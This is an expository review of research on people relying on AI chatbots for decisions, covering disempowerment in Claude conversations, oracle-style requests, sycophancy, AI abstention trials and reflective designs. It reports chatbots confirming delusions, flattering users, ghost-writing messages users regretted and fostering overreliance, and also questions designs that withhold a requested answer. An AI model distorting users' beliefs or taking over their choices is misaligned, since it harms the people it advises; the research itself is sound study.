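Experienced managers can also do worse with AI advice. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the shares with their peers.

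Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The task partly resembles the beauty contest, because a share's price in a month depends on what other investors will then be willing to pay, though it is a forecast rather than a full strategic decision.

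One possible reason is that LLMs give too much weight to recent trends. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs tend to predict that a share's recent rise or fall will continue, although short-term movements often reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. Someone who relied on such a forecast would become more optimistic and more certain, as the executives did. But the study tested the models on their own, so it does not show whether this is what misled people.

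The experiment is better evidence about confidence than about accuracy. All the executives forecast the price of the same share, so the accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's price happened to move afterwards. If it had risen further, the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate than the cautious ones. Forecasts for many companies would help to show whether ChatGPT makes executives' predictions worse in general or whether it happened to encourage optimism about a share that then did worse than they predicted.

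## Dependence on the advisor in everyday use

The Kenyan business owners had their AI mentor for months, but the researchers tracked their profits and didn't track whether they still made decisions without it. Most of the other experiments lasted minutes. Dependence is a lasting pattern, so researchers have to look for it in records of ordinary use or follow the same people over time.

### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

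*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. About 60% of them were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other Claude models read the transcripts. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

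The researchers looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. First, a chatbot might distort the person's beliefs, for example by convincing them that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Second, it might distort their value judgements. The person knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the chatbot subtly pressures them into putting economic needs first. Third, it might distort their actions. The person still wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so they ask the chatbot to write their public comment, and the comment doesn't express their view.

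Transcripts seldom show what people really value or what they do afterwards, so the researchers rated how much potential for harm each conversation had. For beliefs, the rating depends mainly on what the chatbot wrote. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For values and actions, it depends more on how much the user handed over. Someone who trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance has severe potential for distorted values, and someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of life has severe potential for distorted actions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

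| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Actions had the fewest severe cases but the most moderate ones, so the severe rates alone are a poor measure of how often people hand over a single important decision. Rates also differed by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

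In the action category, the chatbot most often wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked it 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say next in a romance. They apparently sent its messages almost unchanged and followed its instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations for four risk factors. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Strong emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and treating the chatbot as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900. One user with severe reliance asked whether to shower or eat first. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe. But Claude rated disempowerment potential and the risk factors from the same transcript, so a user's obvious distress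 could have influenced both ratings. Vulnerable people may also ask for more direction because they need it.

### Why potential is not proven harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their illness. Every consultation therefore has disempowerment potential, but a good doctor who acts in the patient's interests does not disempower them. Similarly, if the accountant has a chatbot write her request for a one-year trial and the letter matches what she means, she has handed over an important action without being harmed.

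The researchers found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed at odds with their values. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had written or helped write messages that users sent to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to. Many immediately regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

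Sharma and colleagues regard these percentages as a minimum, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. But rating errors could inflate such small numbers. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 5,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.02%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. They found no clear cases of distorted value judgements, which may mean that these are rare or that people don't notice them.

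### Higher ratings and an unexplained rise

Users seem to like these conversations. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

When users showed signs of having acted against their values, the share of positive ratings fell below average. This reversal is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings, as one would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false.

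High ratings could encourage developers to train models that take over people's decisions, much as they could encourage flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. This suggests that training of this kind would neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

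In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, so the new models are probably not the only cause. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

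The rise might not reflect any change in how people use Claude. Suppose that, out of 1,000 rated conversations, 300 are complaints about failed tasks and 20 have worrying potential, a rate of 2%. If better models cut the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of the remaining 800. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

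The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish one person who consults Claude ten times a day from ten people who each consult it once. It therefore can't show whether anyone became more dependent.

### Asking for an answer or for help in finding one

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) followed individuals for longer than the experiments on flattery and personal conflicts, which Myra Cheng led. The researchers sorted personal questions by what the user wanted the AI to do. They defined four "oracle" roles, in which the AI supplies the answer, and paired each with a role in which it helps the user find one. The table shows how the accountant might phrase each request.

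| What she wants | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Interpreter: "Does my partner's silence mean no?" | Contextualizer: "What might my partner's silence mean?" |
| A moral judgement | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to take this job?" | Deliberator: "What would people on each side say about whether it's selfish?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options before Friday?" |
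| To express herself | Ghost-writer: "Write to my partner explaining why I'm going." | Editor: "Make this letter to my partner gentler." |

The LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the roles. It agreed with each of two human annotators on about 73% of a test sample, which is reasonable for a task with nine categories, one of them for messages that fit no role.

The roles describe what people request, not what they do with the answers, so using AI as an oracle is not the same as deferring to it. The accountant might ask "Should I take the job?" because she wants an opinion to argue with, and she might follow a strategist's list of options without thinking. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs or actions, and they do not say which questions people should answer themselves.

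They first applied the roles to two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and they used about 60,000 of its messages. ThoughtTrace, from 2026, has about 8,500 messages from 1,058 people. In both, more than 90% of requests to understand someone or make a moral judgement were oracle requests, compared with about 45% when people were choosing what to do.

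The latest version of the paper is more cautious than the first about whether oracle use is growing. In WildChat, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. People asked ChatGPT to interpret situations more often and to set out options less often, but only the increase in interpretation remained significant when the researchers measured both as shares of all messages. In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, and people aged 34 or under made more than older people.

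People also ask their friends "Was that unfair?" rather than requesting a survey of perspectives, so a figure of 90% may be less alarming than it sounds. In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues tried to compare how people seek advice from AIs and from humans. They had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of messages to the "human". Both partners were LLMs (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), but the "human" ones had instructions to imitate a person, so they may have behaved differently enough to account for some of the gap.

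### Fifty-two people's chat histories

The best evidence of change over time comes from 52 Americans who let the researchers' software analyse their chat histories, which contained about 141,000 messages sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The researchers compared each person with their earlier self and found that the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.4 per year. At that rate, someone for whom 50% of personal questions were oracle requests would reach about 58% after one year and 66% after two.

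Most of the growth in oracle requests, however, came from people using chatbots more for everything. Each person's total messages roughly doubled every year, while their oracle requests grew by a factor of about 2.3. Oracle requests did not clearly grow as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the AI to ghost-write. Excluding the writing roles, the share rose. The models also improved over these years, so people may have asked for more decisions because the answers were better.

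Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common, that person ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. After seeing their results, nearly all participants accepted them as accurate, and 19 said they wanted to make fewer oracle requests. The software's labels may have encouraged them to say this, because it called oracle requests "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", which sounds more admirable.

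The participants' reactions do not suggest that most felt trapped. Twenty-five thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 too much and four too little. One participant, who did not sound dependent, described handing decisions to AI during stressful periods and working things out alone again when life returned to normal.

These 52 people are also unusual in that they used chatbots regularly for personal matters, had at least 50 past conversations and were willing to upload them. Of the 139 people who qualified, 87 did not complete the study.

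### Longer use of flattering and personalised models

Sycophancy can make people more confident in their views within minutes, and it might also get them into the habit of asking for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues looked for this habit in data from an earlier trial, in which 1,015 people talked regularly for three weeks to a chatbot that affirmed them (sycophantic), challenged them (challenging) or did neither (balanced). Requests for verdicts, or oracle requests, made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

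The difference is about one extra oracle request per 100 messages. The challenging chatbot had the same effect, so flattery does not seem to be the cause. Perhaps people are more likely to ask which side is right when a chatbot readily takes sides. The difference did not grow over the three weeks, though it probably would have if people were becoming steadily more dependent on the opinionated chatbots.

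Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users is more likely to make them dependent. In their study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them.

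On the last day, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Half of the 20 suggestions were plausible, such as resetting a router, and half were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Akbulut and colleagues measured overreliance by the number of impossible suggestions people submitted. People whose chatbot remembered them submitted 0.12 more on average than people who had used the ordinary chatbot, and those whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary submitted 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

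This result is evidence against a large effect of personalisation on how carefully people check an AI's suggestions, at least after five days. It is weaker evidence about dependence on advice, because few people have much at stake in the uses of a paperclip and the instructions allowed participants to copy as many suggestions as they liked without penalty. Someone could spot every impossible use and still let a familiar chatbot decide whether they should forgive a friend.

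Participants' stated willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose slightly over the five days in all three groups. It started lower in the two personalised groups than in the group with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot that remembered users had nothing to remember on the first day, so memory can't explain the lower start in that group, but the chatbot's different instructions might. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking humans, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that AI caused the decline.

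### Frequent use, deference, lost skill and dependence

Suppose the accountant takes the job and, a year later, uses a chatbot every day. Frequent use alone is weak evidence of dependence, since she may only be looking up tax rules. If she lets the chatbot choose her pension fund because she thinks it knows more than she does, she is willingly deferring on one question. If she later finds she can no longer compare two funds herself, she has lost a skill. She is dependent if she habitually asks the chatbot questions like whether a curt email from her manager calls for an apology.

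Any of these can occur without the others. She might consult the chatbot before every decision but reject half of its answers, which would be dependence with limited deference. She might also be dependent without having lost any skill, if she could still judge the email well herself but never does.

Not every skill is worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need that skill to see their situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, forgetting how to calculate take-home pay would do the accountant little harm. Losing the ability to tell whether she is unhappy at work would be far more serious, because a chatbot can't find that out for her.

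### When deference is reasonable

Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as a fault. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else have authority over them. The researchers suggest that the high ratings for disempowering conversations may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer. Deferring can also save time, and a patient who lets a doctor choose between two blood-pressure tablets will probably get the better one.

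The case for telling a user what to do is strongest when they can't deliberate well at that moment. Sharma and colleagues argue that when a user is in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before protecting their autonomy. A chatbot should direct a person with thoughts of suicide to urgent help rather than ask them to clarify their values.

Even asking for a verdict can help people think. Cheng and colleagues note that oracles and coin tosses have long helped people discover what they already wanted. If the accountant hears "take the job" and is disappointed, she has learned something about what she wants. The researchers worry that LLMs' specific and confident answers leave less room for this than an oracle's ambiguous words. But a coin toss is also definite. The more important difference may be that a coin gives no reasons, so nobody mistakes its answer for a considered judgement.

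The comparison with doctors is weaker for questions about values. Patients can rely on a doctor's training, on professional rules and on evidence about which treatments work. Nobody has a comparable record of how often a chatbot is right about whether to leave a partner. A friend has no such record either, but may have known the person asking for 20 years. So the accountant has better grounds for deferring to a chatbot about how to get something she wants, such as a lower tax bill, than about what to want.

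Even reasonable deference to an advisor can be harmful when it becomes a habit. If someone lets a chatbot settle 50 minor disagreements at work, she misses practice in judging people, which she will need when her partner asks whether they should move back.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can study dependence on an AI adviser by taking it away. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants, a randomly chosen half for two weeks and the other half for one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

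During the two weeks, loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. There was no clear effect on general well-being or time spent working.

The experiment measured loneliness and social contact but not judgement. Its closest measure was a questionnaire on whether people felt competent and in control of their lives, and people can feel competent while making bad decisions. The two groups did not differ on either feeling when the abstention ended, but two weeks later the two-week group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. They might have been starting to regain confidence in their own judgement, or they might just have felt proud of having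 managed without AI.

The sample may have left out the most dependent users, since everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Dropout also differed between the groups, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues found another mismatch between what people said and what they did. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

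A similar test of judgement would need tasks that reveal how people reason. Before the abstention, researchers could record each person's values and a real decision they faced. Afterwards, they could ask each person for the best argument against their own choice, and have markers score the answers without knowing who had abstained. Some questions with right answers would help check accuracy. Months later, researchers could ask whether people still endorsed their decisions.

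Everyone would have to complete some of these tasks without AI more than once. If abstainers did badly on the first day but well by the fourteenth, they had probably only been out of practice. If they still did badly after two weeks, they might have lost a skill or never had it. Researchers couldn't tell which from existing users, because nobody tested them before they started using AI. They would also need to test people who had rarely used AI, give it to them, and keep testing them for a year or more.

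Researchers would also need to record who else people consulted. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, about 8% of the abstainers' comments mentioned asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If abstainers then made better decisions, the reason might be other people's advice rather than thinking alone. A third group could answer one chosen question without either AI or other people's advice, although few people would agree to do that for a decision as important as a new job.

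## Advisors designed to leave the judgement to the user

If a chatbot readily makes decisions for people, they can easily stop making their own. Developers can instead design a chatbot that helps people think but leaves the judgement to them. Researchers have tested several such designs, mostly by recording how people used and rated the chatbots rather than how people's decisions turned out.

Suppose the accountant tells a chatbot about the better-paid post, her reluctant partner and Friday's deadline, then asks, "Should I quit my job?" It could reply in any of these ways:

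- Verdict: "Yes. The new post pays more and is a step up. Accept by Friday, and ask the firm to cover your moving costs."
- Balanced list: "For quitting: higher pay, a more senior role. For staying: your partner's wishes, the cost of moving."
- Questions: "How did you feel after your last move? What would your partner need in order to try it for a year?"

To check the verdict, she has to work backwards to the reasons for it and notice that it leaves out her partner. But she can read it in seconds and skip the check.

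The list lets her weigh the considerations herself, but the chatbot has already chosen which ones to include. Listing two on each side also makes the sides look evenly balanced, although her partner's refusal to move might matter more than everything else.

Answering questions takes the most work, because the user has to supply the evidence as well as weigh it. But she may bring up information that no chatbot could have had. Questions also direct her attention, and in an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even a neutral "thinking partner" temporarily shifted people's value priorities.

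### Questions before an answer

A chatbot can also ask a few clarifying questions before giving a recommendation. This should make the advice fit the user better, but it may also make people less careful with it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online experiment with 180 people.

Each participant considered three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock, and for each one received a recommendation that LLMs had written in advance. Half first answered two questions that GPT-5 had drafted about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. For example, a participant might need a lock fitted within a week and say they wanted to fit it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock that they could fit themselves but that took two weeks to arrive.

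| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions raised acceptance of sound and flawed answers by similar amounts, so they seem to have made people more accepting in general rather than worse at telling the two apart. Some of this increase was reasonable, because people who had stated their preferences got answers that matched them, while the other group got options chosen at random and more often asked for changes as a matter of taste.

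The evidence of reduced scrutiny is clearer within the group that answered questions. Participants pointed out the flaw 23% of the time when it was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. Alternatively, a paragraph that matches someone's stated wishes may look right at a glance. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because the assistant's answers always reflected what people had said.

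Participants who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better and felt less need to double-check, although they didn't trust it more in general. If a chatbot asks the accountant whether she prefers the suburbs and then finds her a suburban flat, she may be less likely to notice that the rent is over her budget.

### Questions instead of an answer

Some systems never give a recommendation. *Extending Chatbots to Probe Users* describes one called ProberBot, a 2022 prototype that questioned investors about their reasoning. The prototype predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest.

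A more recent system, Reflecti-Mate, chooses its questions by tracking what the user has and hasn't considered. It builds on an idea in *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), which measured both how many aspects of a decision people mention and how far they develop each one. These can differ, since a person may mention every aspect briefly or discuss only one at length.

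Reflecti-Mate sorts a user's thoughts into internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (past events). For each category, it calculates

attention = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

average depth = attention / number of thoughts

Suppose the accountant writes down four external thoughts, about pay, rent, tax and the deadline, with five supporting details. The external category scores 9 for attention and 2.25 for depth. She also mentions feeling flattered, without elaborating, so the internal category scores 1 on both. She says nothing about past experience, so that category scores 0. Reflecti-Mate might then broaden her thinking by asking about her last move, or deepen it by asking why the offer flatters her.

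Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested Reflecti-Mate on 128 people facing a major decision, such as changing jobs, having a child or ending a relationship. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone and then answered at least ten questions. Half used Reflecti-Mate, and the other half used a chatbot that was instructed to encourage broad and deep reflection but did not track their thoughts. Both ran on Phi-4 14B, a small Microsoft model.

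Among Reflecti-Mate users, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them "integrate head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how many felt that the questions had helped them elaborate (72% versus 79%). Reflecti-Mate users also wrote with relatively more emotional and intuitive language and less analytical language.

The language results are weak evidence of better reflection. Reflecti-Mate's stock questions asked directly about gut feelings, emotions and past experiences, and the researchers' measure of intuition included past-tense verbs. Someone who answers a question about the past will use the past tense even if they give it little thought. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to reach a decision, so the study can't show whether the questions led to better decisions.

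Covering more categories is not always better, because people may have good reasons for leaving something out. The accountant might ignore her last move because she was 19 and broke at the time. A follow-up, *Why This and Not That?* (2026), describes a version that allows for this. The system points out the pattern it has detected, asks what the user makes of it and lets them choose what to discuss next, instead of silently changing the subject. It does not reveal which direction it would have taken by default.

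### Comments on the user's own plan

ExtendAI asks users to write out a plan and their reasons, then inserts comments into the text. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people with some knowledge of investing used it to adjust an imaginary portfolio. They also used RecommendAI, which suggested specific funds without asking for a plan. Both tools ran on GPT-4o.

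| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

ExtendAI took twice as long as RecommendAI, mainly because people spent about eight minutes writing. One participant said they had followed RecommendAI's suggestions "without thinking too much about it". Another found ExtendAI's comments unhelpful because they didn't say what to do instead. But recommendations evidently didn't stop everyone from thinking, since a third participant reflected more with RecommendAI and a fourth found it harder work because they checked every claim it made.

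Reicherts and colleagues report slightly better outcomes with ExtendAI, but the evidence is mixed. Portfolios became somewhat more balanced across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. The study had 21 participants and no statistical tests, so either difference could be due to chance.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) adds that people in the same study seemed to feel their decisions were more their own with ExtendAI, and tended to blame the AI for poor results with RecommendAI. However, it notes that comments on a finished plan can come too late, because people who have already decided what to do find it hard to accommodate a suggestion that doesn't fit.

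### Making people think first

Asking for a plan before giving feedback resembles cognitive forcing, which refers to techniques that make people think before they see or accept advice. A system might delay its answer or require users to commit to their own answer first. The chatbot could, for instance, ask the accountant which way she is leaning and what her main reason is before it says anything about the job.

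Zheng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that such techniques can reduce overreliance. They also take more effort, and people tend to rate these systems less favourably. In experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, having users answer first helped most under time pressure.

Companies that rely on user ratings may therefore drop such designs, just as they may favour flattering ones. To limit the burden on users, Zheng and colleagues suggest asking for extra effort only where it matters, for example by having users compare a proposed schedule with their own requirements, but they did not test this.

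### Telling people what the AI values

Another approach is to tell people about the adviser without changing its advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the US. Participants wrote two short texts, such as a description of a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o offered to complete their sentences. Some first saw a chart of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as the importance of work, family and religion.

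The AI supplied an average of 36% of the final text for participants who saw no chart and 24% for those who saw the chart at the outset, whose texts were also less alike. Two other groups completed a questionnaire about their own values before seeing the chart, and one of them saw their answers next to the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than participants who saw no chart.

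The main result is hard to interpret because the groups being compared did the tasks in different orders. The people who saw no chart completed the questionnaire before writing, whereas the group with the clear reduction in reliance completed it afterwards. A fairer comparison is among people who completed the questionnaire before writing, some of whom saw the chart in between. That comparison showed no significant effect on reliance.

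The chart may also have worked as a general reminder to be careful, because most of GPT-4o's suggestions were unrelated to the values it showed. People can also use less of an AI's text and still be influenced by it. Biased writing assistants have shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of their suggestions, and Gao and colleagues did not measure opinions.

### Prompting and training models to hold back

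In their study of oracle use, Cheng and colleagues tried to change the models' replies. They call a reply "oracular" if it gives the user an interpretation, decision or script. A reply can be informative without being oracular, for instance if it gives someone facts about doctoral programmes without telling them to apply.

Their simpler method was to add a sentence to the prompt about what the user wanted. All seven models they tested became less oracular when the prompt said that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more oracular when it said that the user wanted a fast answer. The accountant could try this by adding "I want to work this out myself" to her question.

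The other method was to train four small open models further to favour less oracular replies, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as alternatives to thousands of oracular ones. This worked about as well as the added sentence. In both cases, an LLM judged which replies were oracular.

An automated scoring model gave the lowest quality ratings to the models that had become least oracular. Cheng and colleagues also asked 198 people to compare replies from before and after the training. People preferred the less oracular reply 46% of the time, but chose it 53% of the time when asked which would better help them "develop their own interpretation". The question made a real difference, but 53% is not clearly more than half, so the result does not show that people found the new replies more helpful for thinking. The researchers did not test whether such replies change how people reason or what they ask next.

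### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them "with an agenda". It added that most of the document consists of defaults that users and developers can override. In March 2026, the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* listed respect for user freedom among the document's aims. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly supports people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection.

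These aims don't settle how a chatbot should answer the accountant, because a verdict she asked for needn't involve any agenda, and she might endorse relying on it. They also don't show what the models do. When Cheng and colleagues had models infer what each user wanted before replying, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "a fast answer" for 47–58% of the messages, compared with 0–8% for the small open models. These messages had previously received oracular replies, so the rates may not hold for personal questions in general.

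According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses by 65–80% in its internal evaluations, which include a test for encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance. That test concerns attachment to the chatbot, so a model could pass it and still tell users whether to quit their jobs whenever they ask.

### The case for a straight answer

Many people don't want a chatbot that only asks questions. Ten participants in the Reflecti-Mate study complained about this or said they had also expected advice. When Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had shared their chat histories how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with thinking, and six leaned towards direction.

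Tarvirdians and colleagues defend withholding advice as a deliberate "pedagogical trade-off". But the accountant wanted an opinion rather than a lesson. She may have thought about the job for weeks, talked to everyone she trusts, and want one more view before Friday. A chatbot that answers her with more questions overrides her choice about how to deliberate, supposedly to protect her autonomy. The delay could also do real harm to someone who is exhausted or in danger.

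Neutrality can mislead. Suppose a user is deciding whether to move away for a new job, and her present employer hasn't paid her for three months. A list with two points on each side would make the decision look closer than it is. A question can also imply an opinion without stating it. "Have you thought about how lonely your partner would be?" is an argument for staying, and it is harder to dispute than a plain statement that she should stay.

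A chatbot could instead give a view and say what it depends on: "Take the job if your partner is willing to try it for a year. If not, the extra money probably isn't worth the strain." This gives the user something definite to disagree with, and leaves her to find out whether her partner is willing, which the chatbot can't know. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study of pilots that offers some evidence for combining advice with other support. One system recommended an airport, and another highlighted constraints at nearby airports as the pilots worked towards their own choice. The pilots accepted the second system more readily and overrelied on it less, but they decided faster when they had both.

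## Choices that a person's values do not settle

Designs that leave the judgement to the user only work if the user can reach one. Sometimes people can't, however long they think, because their own values don't rank the options. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what AI can contribute to such choices. The argument has five steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs justified beliefs about what her options are, what each could lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it.
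2. In an easy choice, these beliefs are enough to rank the options, and AI can make them more accurate and quicker to form.
3. In a hard choice, the best options are "on a par", so more information won't rank them. The person can commit to one, and AI can at most help her find something to commit to.
4. In a transformative choice, she can't know how much she would value an outcome until she has lived it, and AI can't tell her.
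5. Even if AI could tell her, it couldn't determine whether her present or her future preferences should count.

Villiger concludes that if someone's values don't determine the rational choice without AI, adding AI won't change that.

Villiger's argument is about an ideal adviser: it assumes that users are rational, that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, and that users know roughly how accurate it is. The experiments on flattery and wrong answers show how far real conversations can fall short of this. The assumptions strengthen Villiger's negative claims, because if an ideal adviser can't do something, an ordinary chatbot can't either. But they weaken the positive claims, since an ordinary chatbot may not provide the help that an ideal one could.

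### When one option is better

Suppose the accountant has taken the job and is choosing between two flats. On her own scale, a year in the first flat is worth 100, or only 20 if the landlord sells and she has to move out. The second is worth 80, with no such risk. She puts the chance of a sale at 20%, so

expected value of the first flat = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

and she should take it. Then a chatbot finds a notice that makes the chance of a sale 50%. The expected value falls to 60, and she should take the second flat. The chatbot corrected a belief about the landlord, and her own values did the rest.

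An easy choice in this sense can still take some reflection. The accountant may not know how much she would mind moving again, and a chatbot's questions could help her work it out. She also doesn't have to see every flat in the city. Villiger points out that it is rational to stop searching once the likely gain from another option no longer justifies the effort of finding it, so a short list from an AI can be enough.

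Villiger also cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's warning that a system for predicting what people like can become more accurate by changing their preferences as well as by learning them. Someone who watches enough of the films a streaming service recommends may come to like that kind of film, which makes the recommendations look right.

### Two careers on a par

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers someone choosing between law, which offers financial security, and philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Neither career seems better overall. One might conclude that they are equally good and that she could toss a coin. Chang's small-improvement argument is meant to show that this is wrong:

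1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
2. The same law career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original one.
3. The better-paid law career is still not better than the philosophy career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. So they are not equally good.

An extra $500 a year would decide between two identical job offers. If a person is torn between two careers and adding $500 a year to one leaves them just as torn, the careers were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". They are similar in overall value but so different in kind that the difference matters without making either one better.

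A choice can be easy even when no common unit measures the value of its options. A lifetime achievement clearly adds more to someone's life than a slice of apple pie does, though there is no unit for measuring both.

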